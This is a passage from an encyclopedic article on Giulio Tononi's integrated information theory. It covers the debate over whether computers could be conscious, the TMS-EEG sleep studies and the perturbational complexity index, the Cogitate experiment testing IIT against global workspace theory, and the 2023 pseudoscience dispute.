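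In the essay, Tononi argued that scientists should judge a theory by established facts and not by intuition, which once led people to believe that the Sun orbits the Earth. IIT explains, for example, why people can lose the cerebellum and stay conscious. He also pointed out that looking at a blank wall is a rich experience, because the viewer is aware of a great many places and how they relate to each other, such as left or right, close or far. Something physical must account for these relations, he argued, and a grid has the right causal structure.

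Aaronson replied that seeing a wall does not show what it is like to be one. He also asked how Tononi knew that the cerebellum has no separate consciousness. If intuition cannot rule out a conscious grid, it cannot rule out a conscious cerebellum either, so the cerebellum's supposed lack of consciousness is not evidence for IIT. This objection seems right, and it is a serious problem for the theory's claim to explain the facts.

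Aaronson's objection matters less for the argument about computers. He denied that a high Φ is enough for consciousness but allowed that it might be necessary. Tononi's case against conscious computers needs only the claim that it is necessary. But the grid does weaken the main reason for believing that claim, which is the theory as a whole.

### The same function with different structures

Critics of IIT base an objection on the widely accepted point that machines with different causal structures can do the same thing. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) gives two designs for the circuit that operates an electronic tollbooth, and a driver would see no difference between them. Both store three bits, and each internal state of one matches exactly one state of the other. The first circuit has feedback and a Φ above zero in every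 state. In the second, signals between the components run in one direction only, so Φ is zero.

If IIT is correct, the circuit with feedback has a trace of consciousness and the one without feedback has none, but because they behave identically, no observation of their behavior could confirm this difference. Critics conclude that the theory is either false or untestable. The general form of this objection is called the unfolding argument because it involves converting, or "unfolding", a network with feedback into an equivalent one without it.

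Albantakis and colleagues include their own example of systems that have the same function but different cause-effect structures, and they do not see this as a problem. They test the theory on people, whose consciousness is not in doubt, and then extrapolate to other systems. This method is reasonable, but it leaves a gap in the argument about computers, which depends on whether causal structure or function matters for consciousness. Experiments on people do not easily show which one matters, because both the brain's causal structure and what the brain does change when a person falls asleep.

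### A computer of 117 gates

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, including Koch, Albantakis and Tononi, worked through a small case in full, designing a basic stored-program computer to simulate a system of four logic gates. The computer has 117 gates and does everything the four gates do, according to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), an essay on free will by Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues.

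The four gates form a single complex with a φs above zero and a cause-effect structure with many parts. The computer as a whole has a φs of exactly zero, so at least one way of cutting it up loses nothing. Some of its components, such as the memory registers and the clock, have values above zero, but their cause-effect structures are trivial and would be the same if the computer were simulating another system. The program therefore makes no difference to what experience, if any, the hardware has.

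Tononi and Koch had already suspected in *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere* (2014) that a computer running a brain simulation would break down into many small complexes, because each gate in a digital circuit connects to only a few others.

This one example is enough to prove that, under IIT, two systems can do the same thing and differ in consciousness. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) defends the use of such small models. The example is much weaker evidence about every conventional computer. Tononi and colleagues write that the conclusion does not depend on the size of the computer or of the system it simulates. But the chips that run today's AI models have thousands of units working in parallel, a very different layout from the 117-gate machine, and nobody has calculated φs for such a chip.

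Barrett and colleagues write that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems and that no one has ever computed it for one. To calculate it, researchers have to divide matter into discrete units with discrete states, but current physics describes matter as continuous fields. Until someone solves this problem, a low Φ for real computers remains a prediction from simplified models.

### Simulated brains and simulated stars

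A functionalist might answer that a detailed enough simulation would also reproduce the brain's causal structure. Tononi and Koch (2015) reply in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* that a computer simulation of a giant star does not bend space-time around the computer, because the simulated star has no mass. In their view, consciousness is also a real causal property, so a simulated brain has only simulated consciousness. Any real consciousness would depend on the computer's own hardware, which has little Φ.

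The comparison helps only if consciousness resembles mass. A simulated calculator really does add, and functionalists think consciousness is more like adding. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) makes this more exact by merging any two internal states of a system that would lead to the same outputs for all future inputs. It calls the result the system's "canonical functional structure" and proves that any two systems with the same complete input-output behavior share it. The four gates and the computer that simulates them would then have the same canonical functional structure.

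This answer creates a problem for functionalists, because a giant lookup table, which stores the right response to every possible series of inputs, has the same canonical structure as the system it imitates. They must either accept that the table could be conscious or find some further feature that it lacks. Tononi faces a similar problem with his conscious grid.

### Statements on AI in 2024 and 2026

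In 2024, Tononi and the psychiatrist Charles Raison published *Artificial intelligence, consciousness and psychiatry*, an editorial for clinicians in *World Psychiatry*. It begins with ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning patients' words into questions. Some people took ELIZA for a real therapist, and Tononi and Raison suggest that humans may have an innate tendency to see consciousness in such things.

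A year later, Kaplan, Palitsky and Raison (2025) considered the consequences for patients in *AI and the coming mental health zombie apocalypse*. They expect that chatbots may become better therapists than people, but warn that if IIT is right, patients would still lose contact with another conscious being and would hardly notice the loss.

Tononi's most prominent statement came in October 2026, when Seth, Block and Tononi published *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* in *Nature*. Anil Seth is a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, and Ned Block is a philosopher known for his objections to functionalism. They give these reasons:

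- Intelligence and consciousness are different things, so progress in one is not evidence of the other.
- There are serious problems with computational functionalism.
- Several theories hold that consciousness depends on what a system is made of or how it is built.

They conclude that researchers should assume by default that AI "is not conscious and should not be treated as such". Some people want to protect AI systems in case they can suffer. Gubailovsky (2026), in the Russian magazine article *Три причины, по которым ИИ не обладает сознанием* ("Three reasons why AI does not have consciousness"), reports their reply that uncertainty is not complete ignorance and that talk of "AI rights" takes attention and resources away from beings that certainly can feel.

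The neuroscientist Steve Fleming replied on December 1 with *Unconscious by default?* (Fleming, 2026), which concentrates on the first reason. Seth, Block and Tononi define intelligence as "doing, or performing functions", which covers anything a psychologist could measure in a machine. Under that definition, an ability counts only as more intelligence, however closely it resembles consciousness in humans. Fleming says this settles the question by argument rather than experiment. Research on humans, by contrast, has linked consciousness to functions that experiments can measure, such as a person's ability to judge their own thinking. He also asks why consciousness alone should depend on biology when planning and imagination apparently might not.

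Fleming is right that, under this definition, no test of a machine's abilities could change the conclusion. Tononi would probably agree, since his theory makes such tests irrelevant. He can still cite experiments on the human brain, but applying their results to machines requires an argument, and that argument has the gap described above.

The three *Nature* authors also have different reasons for doubting conscious AI. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. Under IIT, a conscious machine would need hardware with the right causal structure but would not have to be alive. *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of the theory, reports that Tononi and Koch have claimed that a neuromorphic device, an electronic system with connections and activity like the brain's, would be conscious. Engineers can build such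 devices in silicon, so the article's conclusion that "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious" goes further than IIT does. The conscious grid that Tononi described to Aaronson would consist of ordinary logic gates.

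## Experimental tests with Marcello Massimini and the dispute over the theory

The cortex stays active in deep NREM sleep. Tononi and Massimini (2008), in *Why Does Consciousness Fade in Early Sleep?*, point out that cortical neurons fire about as often as in quiet waking and that sensory signals still reach the cortex. Distant areas can even be more synchronized than before sleep. Yet people who wake from deep sleep early in the night often report no experience at all.

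Tononi proposed that the sleeping brain loses its ability to integrate information. It might break up into parts that no longer affect one another, have fewer states available, or both. Recordings alone could not test this, because activity in two areas can vary together without either affecting the other. He needed to activate one part of the cortex and see how the rest responded.

### A magnetic pulse in the sleeping brain

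Tononi and Marcello Massimini, an Italian neuroscientist with posts in Tononi's department and at the University of Milan, compared waking with sleep using transcranial magnetic stimulation with electroencephalography (TMS-EEG). In this method, a coil held against the head produces a magnetic pulse that activates a small patch of cortex through the skull, and a cap of electrodes records the brain's electrical response.

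In *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep* (2005), Massimini, Ferrarelli and colleagues tested six volunteers as they passed from waking into NREM sleep. They aimed the pulses at the right premotor cortex, which is involved in planning movements and has many connections to other areas. The pulses were too weak to make a muscle twitch, and the volunteers did not notice them.

When people were awake, the first response appeared under the coil after about 15 milliseconds. Over the next 300 milliseconds, activity moved to connected areas several centimeters away, including the prefrontal cortex and the matching premotor area in the other hemisphere. In NREM sleep, the first wave was about twice as large, but the response ended within 150 milliseconds and stayed near the coil in all six people. In the lightest stage of sleep, the response spread only as far as the matching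 area in the other hemisphere.

In the University of Wisconsin's press release, *Deep sleep short-circuits brain's grid of connectivity* (2005), Tononi described the sleeping brain as "little islands that can't talk to one another". The larger first wave shows that the sleeping cortex still responds to the pulse but doesn't pass the signal on. Tononi and Massimini suggest that the signal stops because cortical neurons in NREM sleep soon fall silent after a local burst of activity, which is also what produces slow waves.

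Isolated islands in the cortex explained only part of the difference between sleep and waking. In later experiments, the researchers used stronger pulses near the top of the head, over an area connected to much of the cortex. Each pulse set off a full slow wave that spread, in their words, "like an oil spot". The wave traveled far but was much the same everywhere, so a measure of distance alone would have rated it as highly as a waking response.

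### The perturbational complexity index

Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) solved this problem with the perturbational complexity index (PCI) in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. Massimini and Tononi were the senior authors. Calculating the PCI takes five steps.

1. Stimulate the cortex many times and average the responses that 60 electrodes record in the first 300 milliseconds.
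2. Estimate where in the cortex the electrical currents arose, and keep only those that stand out statistically from the activity before the pulse.
3. Put the result into a grid with a row for each place in the cortex and a column for each moment. Each entry is 1 if there was significant activity and 0 if there was not.
4. Compress the grid with the Lempel-Ziv method, which is related to the methods that shrink computer files. It counts how many different patterns a computer needs to rebuild the grid.
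5. Normalize this count for the amount of activity in the grid, so that a response does not score highly just because it is large.

If the grid has L entries and the compression finds c patterns, then

PCI = c · log₂L / (L · H), where H = −p · log₂p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

and p is the share of entries that are 1. This divides the count by roughly what a random grid with the same share of 1s would give.

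If every place in the cortex switched on and off together, one row would describe the whole grid, and the PCI would be close to 0 however far the response spread. If only 5% of places responded, each one irregularly and half of the time, the PCI would be about 0.3. The empty rows of the silent places compress to almost nothing, whereas a random grid would scatter the same number of 1s over all the rows. Real local responses in sleep are also slow and regular, which makes them even easier to compress. Only a response that involves many areas behaving differently scores highly. Pure noise would also score close to 1, so the statistical test in the second step is essential.

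Casali and colleagues analyzed 208 recording sessions from 52 people, some of them from earlier experiments. The participants included patients in a minimally conscious state, who show occasional signs of purposeful behavior, and patients with locked-in syndrome, who are aware but almost completely paralyzed.

| Group | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Healthy, lightly sedated with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
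| Healthy, in NREM sleep or unconscious under anesthesia | 24 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Recently emerged from a minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |

Healthy people's scores when awake did not overlap with their scores when unconscious. Three anesthetics that act on the brain in different ways all lowered the PCI to about the same level as sleep. The location of the pulse did not significantly affect the scores of healthy people.

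These results could still mean that PCI detects wakefulness rather than consciousness. REM sleep can separate the two because people are asleep but often dreaming. Casali and colleagues had REM recordings from only one volunteer, who scored 0.46 and reported a dream on waking. They therefore called for more tests during dreams and under ketamine, an anesthetic that leaves people unresponsive but often conscious.

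### Patients who cannot respond

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues reported those tests in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016). They first measured PCI in 150 people who could report whether they had been conscious, including some who had been dreaming or under ketamine. A cutoff of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious cases without error, but the researchers chose that cutoff to fit these same people, which makes the perfect score less impressive.

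The researchers then tested the cutoff on 81 new patients who could not communicate. It detected 36 of the 38 minimally conscious patients (94.7%), but nine of the 43 patients in a vegetative state (21%) also scored above it. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that these nine may have a capacity for consciousness that their behavior does not show. Tononi had faced this problem as a young man, when he could not tell whether a vegetative patient felt pain. PCI offers some evidence, but nobody can confirm it by asking the patient.

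Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, repeated the test in Moscow with the same cutoff. The test detected 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients, and 4 of 11 unresponsive patients scored high. The replication was not fully independent because Casarotto and Comanducci helped analyze the data, although they did not know the diagnoses. Six months later, the researchers knew the outcomes of three of the high-scoring unresponsive patients. One had become minimally conscious and two had not improved. Three patients are far too few to show whether a high score predicts recovery.

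A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. The pulse produces no response if it lands on damaged cortex, and 13 of the 43 vegetative patients in the 2016 study had no measurable response. In Moscow, half the patients received pulses at only one site, so the test may have missed a more complex response elsewhere.

PCI has since begun to reach clinics. Sinitsyn and colleagues note that diagnostic guidelines gave it a weak recommendation in 2020. In 2026 Barrett and colleagues wrote that doctors had used it to assess brain-injured patients. Melanie Boly, who co-wrote the 2013 and 2016 studies, described it the same year in *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* as still "moving toward clinical use". The method takes time and special equipment. In Moscow, each patient needed a brain scan to guide the coil and a recording session of about three hours.

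### What PCI says about Φ

PCI was inspired by IIT but is a different quantity from Φ. Tononi and his colleagues have sometimes described measures like PCI as approximations of Φ. Barrett and colleagues object that an approximation needs a well-defined target and a known limit on the error. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's in this sense for calculating a rocket's path. PCI is only a proxy for Φ, as a country's economic output is for its standard of living.

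In their view, PCI cannot approximate a brain's Φ because Φ has no defined value for a brain. Calculating Φ requires the probability of each next state given only the present one, but in the usual models of the brain, the next state also depends on what happened earlier. PCI also reflects at most two of the properties on which the theory rests, integration and information. It does not reflect exclusion or composition, on which the theory's more unusual conclusions depend heavily.

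Rival theories can explain the same results. One is global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed. It holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across distant areas, especially through the prefrontal cortex. If a pulse cannot spread through the sleeping cortex, a broadcast presumably cannot either, so GNWT also predicts a low PCI in deep sleep.

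Barrett and colleagues conclude that the PCI results support a "weak" IIT, in which researchers look for brain measures that accompany consciousness, as Tononi and Edelman did with the dynamic core. The results do not show that consciousness is identical with a cause-effect structure. Still, Barrett and colleagues find it hard to imagine anyone developing PCI without some version of IIT.

### The Cogitate experiment

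To test IIT against GNWT, researchers needed an experiment for which the two theories predicted different results. According to The New York Times (2025), Lucia Melloni and other scientists began planning one in 2018. They chose an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree on a test with neutral researchers. The group, known as the Cogitate Consortium, registered in advance the predictions and the conditions for passing or failing. Tononi, Koch and Dehaene helped design the test, but neutral teams collected and analyzed the data.

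Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Of the 256 participants, 120 had functional MRI scans, which show where the brain is active, and 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks the timing of activity from outside the head. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. Participants saw clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for a few target pictures. The analysis concentrated on the non-target pictures so that task-related activity would not confuse the results.

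| Question | Prediction from IIT | Prediction from GNWT |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read what a person sees from brain activity? | Best in the back of the cortex, with nothing to gain from adding the prefrontal cortex | In the prefrontal cortex as well |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the person sees the picture | A short prefrontal burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears |
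| Which areas synchronize? | Visual areas at the back of the brain, for as long as the person sees the picture | The prefrontal cortex and the areas that respond to faces or objects, for a short time |

The first test partly supported both theories. Researchers could tell from brain activity whether participants were seeing faces or objects, with over 95% accuracy using electrodes at the back of the brain and about 70% using prefrontal ones. They could also easily decode the direction a face was turned from activity at the back, but they found almost no trace of it in the prefrontal cortex, even though participants plainly saw it. As IIT predicts, adding prefrontal signals did not improve accuracy.

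IIT passed the test of duration, and GNWT failed it. Of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain, 25 recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the pair of bursts that GNWT predicted. The method could detect such pairs, since it found them in visual areas. IIT's pass was incomplete, however, because information about the direction of a face faded after half a second, although the face stayed on the screen.

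IIT failed the third test. The visual areas synchronized only briefly, at low frequencies, and mostly because they were responding to the same picture. GNWT also failed on the measure that both sides had chosen in advance, but a second, exploratory measure showed short-lived links with the prefrontal cortex. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that electrode coverage was poor for testing IIT's prediction, with only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas and 472 in the prefrontal cortex. MEG, which covers the whole head, did not show the predicted synchrony either.

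The consortium declined to name a winner and let each side add its own interpretation. Tononi's side read the results as support for its view that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness without the prefrontal cortex or a global broadcast.

The experiment offers only limited support for IIT. Participants saw every picture clearly, so the researchers had no unseen pictures for comparison, and lasting activity in visual areas could reflect unconscious visual processing. Other theories also place consciousness at the back of the brain. The synchrony prediction, which Ferrante and colleagues regard as more distinctive of IIT, failed.

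The test also did not test the mathematics of either theory, and supporters of either one could change their minds about which brain areas matter and keep the central idea. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* attributes the lack of a clear result more to the measurements than to the theories. For instance, the Cogitate recordings did not include single neurons. Further tests are under way in animals. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, including Tononi, set out the plan for monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026).

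### The charge of pseudoscience

The consortium first presented its findings in June 2023, and news reports described IIT as a leading theory that had passed serious tests. In September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They argued that the experiments had not tested the theory's core, only side claims, many of which other theories share. They also objected to IIT's implication that very simple systems could be conscious.

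Many of the critics repeated the charge in a 2025 *Nature Neuroscience* commentary, "What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?", arguing that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi and his colleagues replied in the same journal with "Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?". They presented the attack as a sign of crisis in computational functionalism, which IIT challenges by starting from experience.

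The two sides disagree about functionalism, which helps explain why one finds a conscious grid of logic gates absurd and the other accepts it. But someone who rejects functionalism can still ask how to test whether the grid is conscious, and on this point the critics have a strong case. The Cogitate researchers themselves wrote that the core of the theory is difficult to test directly, and Barrett and colleagues go further and argue that its central quantity is undefined for a brain.

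"Pseudoscience" is still the wrong word for it. The Cogitate researchers said the same about the core of GNWT, which few people call pseudoscience. Tononi and his colleagues also agreed in advance on results that would count against them, and one of those results occurred. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025), in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, also examined the charge critically and looked for lessons for the field in the clash.

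Anil Seth also co-wrote the April 2026 assessment by Barrett and colleagues, which defends the theory against two common complaints. One is that it implies panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists almost everywhere. Barrett and colleagues agree that it does, but say nearly all of this consciousness would be "ontological dust" with hardly any content. They suggest calling it "proto-consciousness" and do not think it conflicts with empirical science.

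The other complaint is that the theory implies a grid could be conscious. The theory's defenders reply that an inactive grid would have a high Φ but only a minimal form of consciousness, an experience of empty space in which nothing ever changed. This makes the grid easier to accept, but it creates a problem for the claim by Tononi and his colleagues that Φ measures the quantity of consciousness, because a system could then have an enormous Φ and almost nothing going on in its experience.

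Adrian Owen, who signed the 2023 letter, works on the same medical problem as Massimini. In 2006 he and his colleagues asked a woman in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis, and a brain scan showed that she was following the instruction. His method requires the patient to understand and cooperate, which PCI does not, so the two tests can complement each other whether or not IIT is true.

Barrett and colleagues do not know whether anyone can repair the theory's mathematics and make it fit modern physics. They add that even if someone does, the theory's supporters would still have to prove that no other formula is consistent with the same axioms.
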